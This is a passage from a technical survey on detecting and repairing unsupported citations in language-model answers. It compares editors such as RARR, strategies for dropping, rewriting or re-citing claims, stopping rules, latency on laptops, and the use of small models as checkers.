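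An editor could achieve perfect support by replacing the whole draft with a copied web page. The researchers therefore also measure preservation:

preservation = intent kept (1 or 0) × (1 − characters changed ÷ original length)

The score can't fall below zero. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia. Human raters judged support and intent.

| Text | Editor | Sentences supported (%) | Preservation (%) |
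|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 |
| Reasoning steps | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 |
| Dialogue | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 |

EFEC often shortened a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept most of the text, but more than half of the sentences were still unsupported. It could probably have fixed more of these without larger edits. When the researchers corrected 30 factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, the corrected answers had a preservation score of 88%.

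RARR's gains are modest partly because it edits only when the evidence disagrees with the draft. If it finds no evidence about a claim, it usually leaves the claim in. This caution also helps prevent unjustified edits. RARR left unchanged 90% of the factual answers that already had near-perfect support, but without the agreement check, it made changes that the evidence didn't justify. In one draft, it changed the explanation for how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef from "ocean currents" to "ballast water". The evidence was a passage saying that ships' ballast water often spreads marine species, which didn't mention that starfish.

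Some bad edits passed the check. RARR changed a 1980s television series' network from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, because a page advertised the series there. It also correctly changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left in the later conclusion that he could count to five on one hand, which no longer followed.

If a system uses a draft's claims as search queries, it may find pages that repeat the draft's mistakes. For a draft that said California grows the most peaches, searching with that sentence found an article with the same claim. Searching with the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article that named South Carolina.

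Later results suggest that more of the benefit comes from finding evidence than from editing. In *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) search with individual facts from the draft instead of questions. With GPT-3.5 on NQ questions, their system already led RARR before editing, with a support score of 0.665 compared with 0.508. Editing raised the scores to 0.681 and 0.556.

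### Dropping against rewriting

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three repairs on the same 916 answers, which a detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. A checker marked 3,014 of the answers' 7,926 claims as unsupported. The first method deleted all the unsupported claims. The second tried to replace each one with text from the source, and deleted it if that failed. The third tried to rewrite each one first, and used the second method if that failed.

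Every replacement had to pass a fresh check, and the system rejected any that contained names, dates or numbers missing from the source. The rewriting model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed. The table uses verdicts from Llama-3.1-70B, which is from a different model family than the checker.

| Repair | Claims kept | Answers still judged to have unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
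| Drop | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Source text, else drop | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, else source text, else drop | 79.3% | 70.5% |

Trying a rewrite first kept 17 percentage points more of the claims than dropping did, but left apparent faults in 5 points more of the answers. That seems a good trade for most uses, though a kept claim may no longer be useful. When a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere failed, the second method replaced it with a sentence about the menu, which counted as kept in the study. The rewriting model instead removed two unsupported adjectives, shortening the claim to "The ambiance is classy and casual".

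The judge was also far too strict. It reported faults in 78% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Two other judges ranked the repairs in the same order but measured different gaps between them, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

The checker's false alarms are a bigger problem for a working loop. Among claims the researchers could match to human annotations, the checker caught 86% of the unsupported ones, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers. A loop that edits whenever it can't confirm support will damage many sound claims. RARR has the opposite weakness, because it edits only contradicted claims and so leaves many unsupported ones.

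With a 4-billion-parameter writer, Chaganti found that the choice of repair hardly mattered and that none improved trustworthy coverage.

### Moving or flagging a citation

Changing a sentence's citation but not its wording can't introduce a new factual error into the sentence, but it can attach a bad source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks each replacement source before using it. If a citation fails, the tool picks the best match among the other passages using BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared words. The checker then tests that passage, and the tool changes the citation only if the passage passes.

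In one case, the draft claimed that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information, but the cited passage said only that developers train models on potentially sensitive data. BM25 found a passage on how such attacks measure leaks, the checker approved it, and the tool replaced the citation without changing the sentence.

On questions about scientific papers, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. Language models asked to choose the passage were right between 51% and 76% of the time, depending on the model. BM25 takes little compute, but it can't distinguish support from contradiction, because a passage that refutes a claim often uses the same words, so the second check is essential. In the Aldmouth example, BM25 might well choose the council forecast, and the second check would have to detect that a forecast isn't a measurement.

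In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) also correct citations after writing, and report a 15.46% relative improvement in their system's overall accuracy. But re-citing works only if a better source is available. Most of the truly unsupported claims in the answers that Goo and colleagues examined had no support in any of the passages, so the tool left those sentences in place and marked them as unverified.

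They also set the flagging threshold to catch a chosen share of unsupported citations. Take n citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and sort them by the checker's score from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α, the threshold is the k-th score, where:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. The tool then flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. If new errors resemble the examples, it will catch at least 90% of them on average.

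That condition is hard to meet. The examples were unrelated passages from the same papers, which are easy to reject. When a passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim, which is harder to detect, a threshold set to catch 90% caught only 37%. Anyone using this method should collect examples of the mistakes their own writing model makes.

### SourceMinds

SourceMinds combines several repairs. Hasan, Anik and colleagues built it for a shared task in which systems write fact-checking articles (*SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026). Each system receives a claim, a verdict and an average of 7.8 source articles. SourceMinds uses Qwen2.5-32B to plan and write an article of 250 to 450 words.

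SourceMinds sends the draft for self-critique only if it has fewer than three citations, cites fewer than two sources, or contains a substantial factual sentence with no citation. The same model then rewrites or removes unsupported sentences, or changes their citations. If the revision is too short, too long or has lost all its citations, SourceMinds keeps the original draft.

This gate saves computation, but it counts citations without checking whether the sources support the claims. A draft with three wrong citations to two sources would skip the critique, as long as every factual sentence had a citation.

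An entailment model then supports three passes of citation auditing:

1. **Invalid citations.** The system removes links to anything outside the supplied articles.
2. **Missing citations.** For each uncited factual sentence, it finds the three most similar source passages. It adds a citation if the entailment model gives one of them a score above 0.5.
3. **Redundant citations.** If a sentence has several citations, it removes one when the others still support the sentence with a score above 0.5 and the score changes by no more than 0.05.

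None of these passes checks whether a sentence's only citation supports it. The mistake in "Ring-road traffic rose by a third (C)" would get through all three, because C is a supplied source, the sentence has a citation, and there is no second citation to remove. The self-critique might catch the mistake, but only if something else in the draft triggers the critique. Checking existing citations for support would be an obvious improvement, since the entailment model is already running.

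The official results cover 1,158 claims:

| Measure | Baseline | SourceMinds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four scores below | 0.272 | 0.329 |
| Share of the supplied sources cited (evidence coverage) | 0.329 | 0.394 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.339 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.337 |
| Entailment with a human-written article | 0.298 | 0.245 |

The citation scores are clearly better than the baseline's, but no ablation isolates the audit's effect. SourceMinds has its own method for selecting evidence, a written plan, and a prompt that requires a citation after every factual sentence, and any of these could explain the gain. The third pass also removes citations by nearly the same rule that the precision score uses to penalize them.

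The recall score covers only sentences with citations, so the judge found full support for about 34% of those sentences. Hasan and colleagues attribute the low entailment score to the articles citing evidence sentence by sentence without reproducing the human writer's argument. The length of the human articles, which average 2,105 words, may also matter because the entailment score partly depends on how much of them the generated article covers.

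### Citing during or after writing

A loop can also draft the answer without citations and add them all at the end. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares this on four datasets with citing during writing. The table shows the versions of both methods that retrieved evidence and used Llama-3.1-8B. Correctness is the F1 score of the citations against a list of expected ones, and coverage is the share of expected citations that appear in the answer.

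| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing during writing on all four datasets, but higher correctness only on ALCE, and by a small margin. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards as the default for high-stakes uses, partly because human raters found that 78% of the answers it produced had support for every claim, against 69% for citing during writing. But those figures average over several methods that differ in more than when they add citations.

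The scores have other problems. The study defines coverage and citation recall in almost the same words, yet the two often differ widely. On ALCE, the version that cited afterwards without retrieving any evidence scored 0.88 for correctness, more than twice any other method's score, and the study doesn't explain why. The automatic scores also compare citations with a list instead of testing whether the source supports the claim, so they don't measure the support rate.

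On this evidence, adding citations afterwards helps an answer cite more of the expected sources, but doesn't reliably make the citations more accurate. A sensible compromise is to cite during writing, then add or replace citations afterwards only where they are missing or fail the check.

### When to stop

Each round of repair can fix some claims and break others. Most loops stop when every claim passes or after a fixed number of rounds, since some claims may never pass and others may pass only because the checker makes a mistake.

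Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, measured what one and two rounds achieve. VerityGate checks explanations of credit card recommendations that an optimization program has calculated. The writer produces its explanation together with a list of claims, and declares what each claim relies on. Four rules, none of which uses a language model, then test each claim:

1. The evidence identifiers it declares must exist in the program's output.
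2. The entities, such as cards and spending categories, must be on an allowed list.
3. The numbers must exactly match allowed numbers.
4. The evidence must be the right type for the claim. For example, a claim that justifies a card's fee must cite the calculation of when the fee pays for itself.

VerityGate compares these declarations with structured data and never checks prose against documents. The rules miss any number that the writer mentions in a sentence but doesn't declare. The share of claims that pass is therefore not a support rate, but the experiment is still useful for studying repeated repair.

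The system sends failed claims back with the specific errors and checks the new list of claims. It keeps whichever list has fewer failures and shows the user only the claims that pass. Each model wrote 150 explanations with full access to the evidence.

| Writer | Claims that pass | Change in points (95% interval) | Verified claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | +8.3 (4.3 to 12.5) | 1.60 → 1.74 |
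| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | +1.2 (−1.3 to 3.6) | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | +2.2 (0.4 to 4.1) | 7.15 → 6.67 |

One round of repair clearly raised the weakest model's pass rate. Sonnet's pass rate also rose, but its answers had 0.47 fewer verified claims on average because it wrote fewer claims overall. Llama lost 0.71 verified claims per answer with no clear gain in its pass rate. A second round changed Sonnet's pass rate by 0.77 points (interval −1.22 to 2.81), so it may have had no effect.

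The rule for choosing between lists probably contributes to the loss. If the first list has ten passing claims and five failures, and the second has three passing and four failures, VerityGate keeps the second. Since the system removes failed claims anyway, keeping the list with more passing claims would be better.

Some failures also came from the rules themselves. VerityGate rejected "2400.0" where the allowed number was "2400.00". After one round, all 841 of Sonnet's failed claims broke the rule about evidence types. If a claim keeps failing the same rule, the builder should check the rule or the instructions before running more rounds.

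In research on other tasks, the first round of revision also produces most of the improvement. In *SEPAL* (2026), where models revise answers to questions after criticism, the first round produced 89% of the final gain in accuracy. Three more rounds corrected another 1.29% of the answers but introduced errors in another 0.89%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) likewise reports almost no gain after the first revision. VTG, which searches again after each failure, is a partial exception. Another round makes more sense if the editor has new information.

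*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) points out that a fixed limit can't detect when repair stops helping, and that the checker's scores can rise while actual quality doesn't. A builder can set the limit more carefully by labelling a sample of claims before and after each round, and stopping at the round where repairs start to spoil as many claims as they fix.

*VERGE* (2026), which extracts cancer symptoms from clinical notes, has a stricter stopping rule. It sends every correction back to the checker, even if the editor changed only the evidence. After five rounds, it stops and sends unresolved claims to a person.

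### A repair procedure

The last few failures can matter a great deal to a reader. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, found that company filings contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims in 1,440 memos, depending on the system that wrote them, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. If each of 50 claims has an independent 1.2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 45% (1 − 0.988⁵⁰). A loop should therefore mark any known failure it leaves in the answer.

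The following order tries the least destructive repairs first:

1. **Confirm the failure.** Check the claim against the full cited source, preferably with a second checker. If it passes, leave it alone.
2. **Rewrite if the source covers the point.** Make the smallest change that matches the evidence, such as "a tenth" for "a third". Don't look for another source just because it agrees with the original claim.
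3. **Re-cite if the source doesn't cover the point.** Try the other sources already collected, and test the new one before moving the citation.
4. **Search once more if none of them works.** Use a neutral question instead of the claim itself. If the new evidence differs from the claim, rewrite the claim to match.
5. **Check every changed sentence again.** Test all its claims, because an edit to one can affect another. Also check later sentences that depend on it, and reject any new name, date or number that isn't in the source.
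6. **Stop after one round.** Allow a second only if a search has found new evidence, or if tests on labelled answers show a benefit. Keep the version with more supported claims, not simply the one with fewer failures.
7. **Deal with what still fails.** Drop minor claims. If someone will review the answer, flag the important ones. Otherwise, replace them with a plain statement that the sources don't settle the point, and record every claim removed so that the loss of coverage is visible.

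## What the loop costs and gains on a small model

A small model can run on a laptop, so the user pays no fee per answer and the sources never leave the machine. But a laptop is slow, and a loop multiplies the work. VeriCite makes up to 12 calls to the writing model, and CAMS takes about eight times as much work as a single call. Before copying such a design, a builder needs to know how long each step will take and whether a small model can use a failed check to improve its answer.

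### How long the loop takes

A language model spends its time reading its input and writing its output, and on a laptop it reads roughly ten times faster than it writes. The time for a draft and one round of repair is approximately:

time = drafting + checking + repairing

drafting = P ÷ r + A ÷ w

checking = n × k × c

repairing = m × (E ÷ r + R ÷ w + k × c)

The writer reads r tokens per second and writes w. Its prompt, including the source excerpts, is P tokens long, and its answer is A tokens long. The answer has n claims, and the checker compares each one with k passages at c seconds per comparison. For each of the m claims that fail, the writer rereads E tokens and writes R, and the checker tests the new version. A writer that checks itself can read the whole page at once, so k is 1 and c is the time it takes to read the page and write a verdict. The formula leaves out the time spent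 searching and splitting sentences into claims.

For the writer, oMLX's community benchmark page *Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507* lists the speed of a 4-billion-parameter model on Apple's M4 Pro chip. The model read 605 tokens per second and wrote 64 with 4,000 tokens of context. With 16,000 tokens of context, it read 438 and wrote 32. For the checker, *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) timed a 184-million-parameter DeBERTa entailment model on an M4 laptop's CPU. The model made 3.9 comparisons per second with source passages of up to 800 characters.

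Suppose the writer reads a 4,000-token prompt and makes 20 cited claims in 1,600 tokens. Each claim cites a page of 8,000 characters, which is about 2,000 tokens, or ten passages for the entailment model. The sources support 58% of the claims, and the checker passes 80% of the supported claims and 20% of the unsupported ones, so it flags about nine claims, about two of them wrongly. The writer reads 2,100 tokens for each check or rewrite. A verdict takes 15 tokens and a rewritten claim takes 40.

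| Step | Entailment checker | Writer checks itself |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the answer | 32 s | 32 s |
| Check 20 claims | 51 s | 74 s |
| Reread the sources and rewrite nine claims | 37 s | 37 s |
| Check the nine new versions | 23 s | 33 s |
| Total | 143 s | 176 s |

The loop takes four to six times as long as the draft alone. If it only dropped the failed claims, the totals would be 83 and 106 seconds.

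The entailment model is far smaller than the writer but not much faster, because it runs on the main processor and has to read each page in ten pieces. It can start checking the first claims while the writer is still drafting on the graphics processor. It may also be much faster on short texts. Kumar (2026), in *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, measured 0.58 seconds per claim on an M3 Pro laptop for describing a video frame and running a small entailment model on the description. Describing a frame alone took 0.56 seconds, so the entailment step apparently took almost no time. Long pages can require many more comparisons. The system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) allows up to 31 passages per claim. For 20 claims that is 620 comparisons, which would take 159 seconds at the speed given above for the entailment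 model here. That system's checker is also more than twice as large as this one.

A model that checks its own claims can save time by grouping them by source and keeping each page in memory after reading it. If the 20 claims cite only ten pages, this cuts 33 seconds from the first round of checks and makes that round faster than the entailment model's. Running several requests at once helps less, because the reported gains are in writing speed and 94% of a self-check is reading. Running four at a time raised writing speed by 72% in oMLX's benchmark, and *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports a gain of 2.6 times for an 8-billion-parameter model on a faster chip.

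These totals are probably a little low. The benchmark's peak memory of 2.9 GB suggests that the model stored about four bits per parameter, since eight bits would take at least 4 GB. A model at eight bits would write more slowly. The software also affects speed, and *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025) ranks MLX, the framework behind oMLX, well ahead of the popular program Ollama.

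Checking only the 1,500 characters of each source that the writer was given would cut the totals to 59 and 74 seconds, but it can make the checker less accurate. Faujdar and Kadvani tested their checker on summaries of documents with a median length of 3,458 characters. When it was given only the first 800, it ranked an altered summary as more suspect than a faithful one 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 1,600 characters, it reached 63%. Comparing every sentence with every passage gave 68%, but took about 20 times as many comparisons. On short answers to questions, it reached 80% with 800 characters.

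### Can a small model repair its own claims?

A self-check can be about as fast as a separate checker, so the choice between them depends mainly on accuracy. In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) separated the skill of noticing a wrong answer from the skill of correcting it. They trained LLaMA-2-13B and Gemma-7B to correct their own answers to maths and commonsense questions. To produce the training examples, each model compared its wrong solutions with correct ones and explained the mistakes.

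The researchers then used the same trained corrector but varied what picked the answers to correct. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2-13B. "Came out right" is the share of the picked answers that were correct afterwards.

| Who picked the answers | Maths: picked | Commonsense: picked | Maths: came out right | Commonsense: came out right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, trained as a checker | 19.0% | 3.0% | 10.8% | 33.3% |
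| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 38.8% | 15.6% | 40.9% |
| An answer key | 62.8% | 30.3% | 14.0% | 54.3% |

The small checker missed most of the wrong answers, and on commonsense questions it flagged almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the checker limits self-correction more than the corrector does, but the corrector seems to have been weak as well. In the answer-key row, where the model worked only on maths answers that were certainly wrong, it fixed one in seven, up from one in 25 before the extra training.

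More recent models have the same trouble noticing their mistakes. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve maths problems and state their confidence after every step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. When Theron replaced the confidence at that step with 10% and let the models continue, they recovered 4 to 23 percentage points more often than with 95% in its place. But inserting low confidence after a correct step made them abandon correct work.

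An outside checker therefore helps only if enough of its alarms are right. If an alarm raises the success rate by G points after a wrong step and lowers it by L points after a sound one, the break-even share of correct alarms is:

L ÷ (G + L)

| Model | G | L | Share of alarms that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 3.5 | 36% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 22.5 | 18.1 | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 13.0 | 56% |
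| Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 7.6 | 67% |

In the laptop example, 74% of the claims that the checker flags are unsupported, which is enough for all four. In the repair test by Mulakkayala and colleagues, only 40% of the flagged claims were unsupported, which is too few for three of the four. As with deletion, a better draft makes the condition harder to meet, because a larger share of the flagged claims are then supported.

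These percentages come from maths and won't carry over exactly to citations. Rewriting a claim to match its source is presumably easier than finding an error in a calculation, and a loop can check the new version before accepting it.

The evidence on cited claims is thinner. Kumar's system answers questions about a video and cites a timestamp for each claim. One model describes the cited frame without seeing the claim, and a judge then compares the description with the claim. When the 3-billion-parameter writer was the judge and had a strict prompt, it rejected all 40 of its own claims, one of them because "squirrel" in the claim didn't match "squirrel character" in the description. With a more tolerant prompt, it accepted all 40. A small entailment model rejected 11 of the 14 claims that answered trick questions and none of the 19 about things the video did contain. Kumar tested only one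 video, and two tables in the study give different figures for the share of claims the entailment model rejected overall (30% and 68%). But a separate entailment model also did better when Qian and colleagues compared checkers with an 8-billion-parameter writer.

Training can make a small model a better checker. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models to judge their own maths answers, then had them judge another model's solutions. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 64% to 70% for the largest, with 7 billion. Training on solving problems instead did not improve the smallest model's judging, but it raised the largest model's accuracy to 69%. Training in checking therefore seems to matter most for very small models.

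Several rounds of self-checking are a bad idea. According to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models get worse over these rounds at recognizing the correct answers that remain in the loop, although their corrections still fix more answers than they spoil.

### A 4B writer on a 24 GB laptop

Chaganti's July 2026 study tests repair on cited answers directly. The model writing the answers is Qwen3-4B-Instruct at eight bits per parameter, running on an M4 Pro laptop with 24 GB of memory. Each of the 63 tasks is built from a recent paper on machine learning or language technology. The paper's title and abstract serve as the research question, and its reference list, which averages 17.7 papers, is the list of sources a good answer should cite. The system searches a fixed collection of 1,062 papers that includes every listed one, so if an answer doesn't cite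 a listed paper, either the search missed it or the model left it out.

A DeBERTa entailment model scores whether the cited papers support the claims. The checker inside the loop comes from a different model family, so no model scores its own repairs.

The repair experiment used short answers and short excerpts from each source. The last row is for a plain draft that the writer produced from the listed papers instead of search results.

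| Version | Support rate | Source coverage | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | 0.437 | 0.385 | 0.168 |
| Failed claims dropped | 0.689 | 0.267 | 0.184 |
| Failed claims rewritten | 0.659 | 0.299 | 0.197 |
| Failed claims re-cited | 0.672 | 0.275 | 0.185 |
| Plain draft from the listed papers | 0.289 | 0.565 | 0.163 |

All three repairs raised the support rate by more than 20 percentage points, but they also reduced the number of sources cited. On a task with 18 listed papers, the plain draft would cite about seven, and the version with dropped claims about five. Rewriting and re-citing kept only slightly more sources than dropping claims did, probably because many of those repairs ended with the writer removing a citation without replacing it.

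In Chaganti's table, the plain draft scores 0.168 on trustworthy coverage and the repaired versions score 0.184 to 0.197, a gain of 10% to 17%. These scores don't quite fit Chaganti's conclusion that every version is near 0.19 and no repair beats the plain draft. Chaganti ran no significance test on this experiment, so the gain could be due to chance.

The study's other experiment, which used the same 63 tasks, gives a rough idea of the noise. Its 95% interval for a change in trustworthy coverage extended about 0.025 either way. If the repair scores vary as much, the gains from dropping (0.016) and re-citing (0.017) could easily be due to chance, while the gain from rewriting (0.029) is borderline.

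In the repair table, trustworthy coverage also exactly equals the average support rate times the average source coverage. In the other experiment, the scores are up to 0.022 lower than that product, apparently because Chaganti multiplied the two within each task and then averaged the results. Calculating the repair scores that way could change the gains by as much as their full size. The results therefore don't establish whether repair improves trustworthy coverage.

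#### Showing the writer more of each source

The other experiment left out repair and varied how much of each source the writer saw. The answers were long, up to a limit of 2,000 tokens. All columns except the last are for sources that the search found.

| Characters per source | Support rate | Trustworthy coverage | Cited claims | Output tokens | Support rate, listed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
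| 400 | 0.446 | 0.179 | 19.2 | 1,439 | 0.367 |
| 800 | 0.554 | 0.216 | 19.9 | 1,571 | 0.513 |
| 1,200 | 0.572 | 0.219 | 18.6 | 1,623 | 0.524 |
| 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.222 | 20.7 | 1,674 | 0.580 |

Most of the improvement came between 400 and 800 characters. From 400 to 1,500 characters, the support rate rose from 0.45 to 0.58, with about 235 more output tokens. Multiplying the averages gives about 8.6 supported claims per answer at 400 characters and 12.0 at 1,500, so the writer didn't raise the rate by making fewer claims. Chaganti doesn't give claim counts for the repairs, so the same calculation isn't possible for them.

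Trustworthy coverage rose by 0.043 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.07), a statistically clear gain, though Chaganti describes it as nearly flat. The gain came entirely from better support, since source coverage stayed near 0.40. The search found only 43% of the listed papers, and the writer cited more than 90% of those, so a loop that never searches again can barely raise source coverage.

Support also rose under a second judge, HHEM, from 0.44 to 0.61. But the two judges agreed on only 75% of 9,226 claims, and nobody compared either with human readers on these papers. The excerpts always start at the beginning of a paper, so the longer ones reach past the abstract, and it is unclear whether the writer benefited from more text or from different text. Even with 1,500-character excerpts, the cited papers did not support 42% of the claims.

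The extra reading takes little time. With ten sources, 1,100 more characters from each would add about 2,750 tokens to the prompt. At the benchmark speeds, reading those tokens and writing 235 more takes about eight seconds. Chaganti reports that tasks took around 45 seconds, with no noticeable penalty for longer excerpts. The study gives no times or token counts for the repairs. By the formula above, one round of checking and rewriting would add almost two minutes to a long answer, and less to the short answers in the repair experiment.

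These numbers don't show whether repair works better than longer excerpts, because the support rate of 0.66 to 0.69 with repair comes from short answers and short excerpts, while the 0.58 with longer excerpts comes from long answers. Chaganti also didn't test repair on drafts written from longer excerpts, the combination a builder would most want to know about. In the repair experiment, dropping failed claims multiplied the odds of support by 2.9. If it did the same for a draft at 0.58, the support rate would reach about 0.80. That may be optimistic, because the errors that remain with longer excerpts could be harder for the checker to catch. Given the loop's drawbacks, it makes sense to lengthen the excerpts first and then test whether a loop still adds enough.

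The results also come from a single 4B model run with one random seed. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Given the right document, the 4B model Gemma 4 was about as faithful to it as a 397B Qwen model, which contradicted or went beyond the document in 1% to 4% of answers. An older small model, Gemma 3n, was about half as faithful as Gemma 4, and changing the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Replacing the writer model may therefore be more efficient than repairing its drafts, although the task in *MAM-AI* was easier than writing a research brief from search results.

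### Ways to check less

The simplest way to run fewer checks is to skip the claims least likely to fail. Theron's results suggest that a small writing model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which claims those are. Whether a claim contains a number, a cause or a comparison is probably a better guide, since misattributed figures and overstated causes are common faults. None of the studies above tests such rules on citations, so a builder would have to test them on a labelled sample.

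Suppose the rules select half of the 20 claims, and those ten include 80% of the unsupported ones. The first round of entailment checks then takes 26 seconds instead of 51. A checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims it checks will catch 64% of all the unsupported claims, instead of 80%. If the ten claims were selected at random, it would catch only 40% on average. The answer should mark the claims that the loop skipped, because readers will otherwise assume they passed.

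The loop can also check every claim against less text. The evaluation method in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences, ranks them by relevance to the claim and checks the claim against only the top five. In the laptop example, checking five passages per claim instead of ten would save the same 26 seconds, minus the time for ranking. Ranking passages is safer than reading only the start of the page, though it can miss a caveat in another paragraph.

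A further option is a cascade like GauntletScore's, in which a costly checker sees only the claims that a cheap one leaves undecided. If the cheap check costs c₁, the costly one c₂, and the cheap checker settles a share q of the claims:

cost per claim = c₁ + (1 − q) × c₂

The cascade saves money or time only if q is greater than c₁ ÷ c₂. On the laptop, the entailment check takes 2.6 seconds per claim and the self-check takes 3.7, so the entailment model would have to settle more than 69% of the claims. That would be hard to reach, since the two fast models in GauntletScore settled a fifth. A cascade makes more sense when the expensive checker is a frontier model on a server, but the claims and sources then have to leave the laptop.

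*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares a decision model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. It finds no statistically significant difference in accuracy, though GPT-6 Astra costs 187 times as much. In a cascade, where the decision model refers its least confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra, the two accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, against 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone, because nothing corrects the decision model's mistakes on the claims it keeps. The sample was too small to show that referring the least confident verdicts works better than referring random ones.

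The rule for sending claims to a larger checker should depend on which mistake is worse, accepting an unsupported claim or rejecting a supported one. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* accepts the small entailment model's verdict only when it finds support with more than 99% confidence, and sends everything else to a large model, so a loop with this rule never deletes a claim based only on the small model's verdict. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows mathematically that the best policy has two thresholds. The system accepts claims that score above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the more compute-intensive checker.

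The system in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) also chooses between two small checkers, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. It adjusts its thresholds and how it chooses a checker as verdicts from the costly checker come in. On maths problems, it picked the smaller checker 55% of the time for easy problems and 19% for hard ones. Across four sets of maths, logic and factual questions, the system cost 26% to 37% as much as sending every answer to the costly checker.

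Their system kept wrong acceptances and wrong rejections each below a target of 20%. With the smaller checker alone and a simpler method for setting thresholds, it accepted 77% of the incorrect maths answers. Routing doesn't explain the whole difference, because the full system also used the level of agreement among five generated answers, a signal that a loop writing only one draft wouldn't have.

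The design's spot checks would transfer easily to citations. The system occasionally sends the larger checker an answer that the small one has already confidently accepted or rejected. Without these checks, the system couldn't detect that the small checker had become too lenient.

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) proposes a way to compare such arrangements before building them. It measures three things for each checker on a labelled sample: how often it agrees with correct answers, how often it agrees with wrong ones, and what a check costs. For citations, the first two are the shares s and f from the deletion formula. The method uses these figures to estimate the cost and coverage of each possible cascade, then uses separate labelled data to select one that meets a chosen error limit. This last step matters because two checkers often make the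 same mistakes, which can make a cascade perform worse than their separate scores suggest.

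## Changing the writer's inputs or training instead of adding a check

A loop deals with bad citations after the writer produces them, but it may take less effort or computing time to have the writer produce fewer. In Chaganti's tests, showing a 4-billion-parameter writer longer source excerpts raised its support rate from 0.45 to 0.58. A builder can also change which text the writer reads, add an instruction, or train the model to cite better. These options take effort and computing time that could go to a loop, though a builder can also combine them with one.

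### Tracing errors to one agent

The builder of a research system with several agents first has to find out which agent causes the errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, from August 2026, describes a way to do this and applies it to three open systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report.

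The method starts with a sentence in the report whose citations don't support it. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, compares the sentence with the material the orchestrator received and asks four questions in order:

1. Does the material support the sentence? If not, the orchestrator hallucinated it.
2. Do the parts of the material that carry citations support it without the rest? If not, the orchestrator relied on uncited material.
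3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the orchestrator left it out.
4. Do the parts whose citations the sentence repeats support it? If not, its citations are insufficient.

If the sentence passes, the orchestrator faithfully repeated a mistake in the passage it was given, so the method applies the same test to the agent that supplied the passage. In one case, a search tool's summary included an invented commitment by the US Space Force to put tracking data into shared databases. A researcher repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator repeated it with the same links, so only the search summary failed the test.

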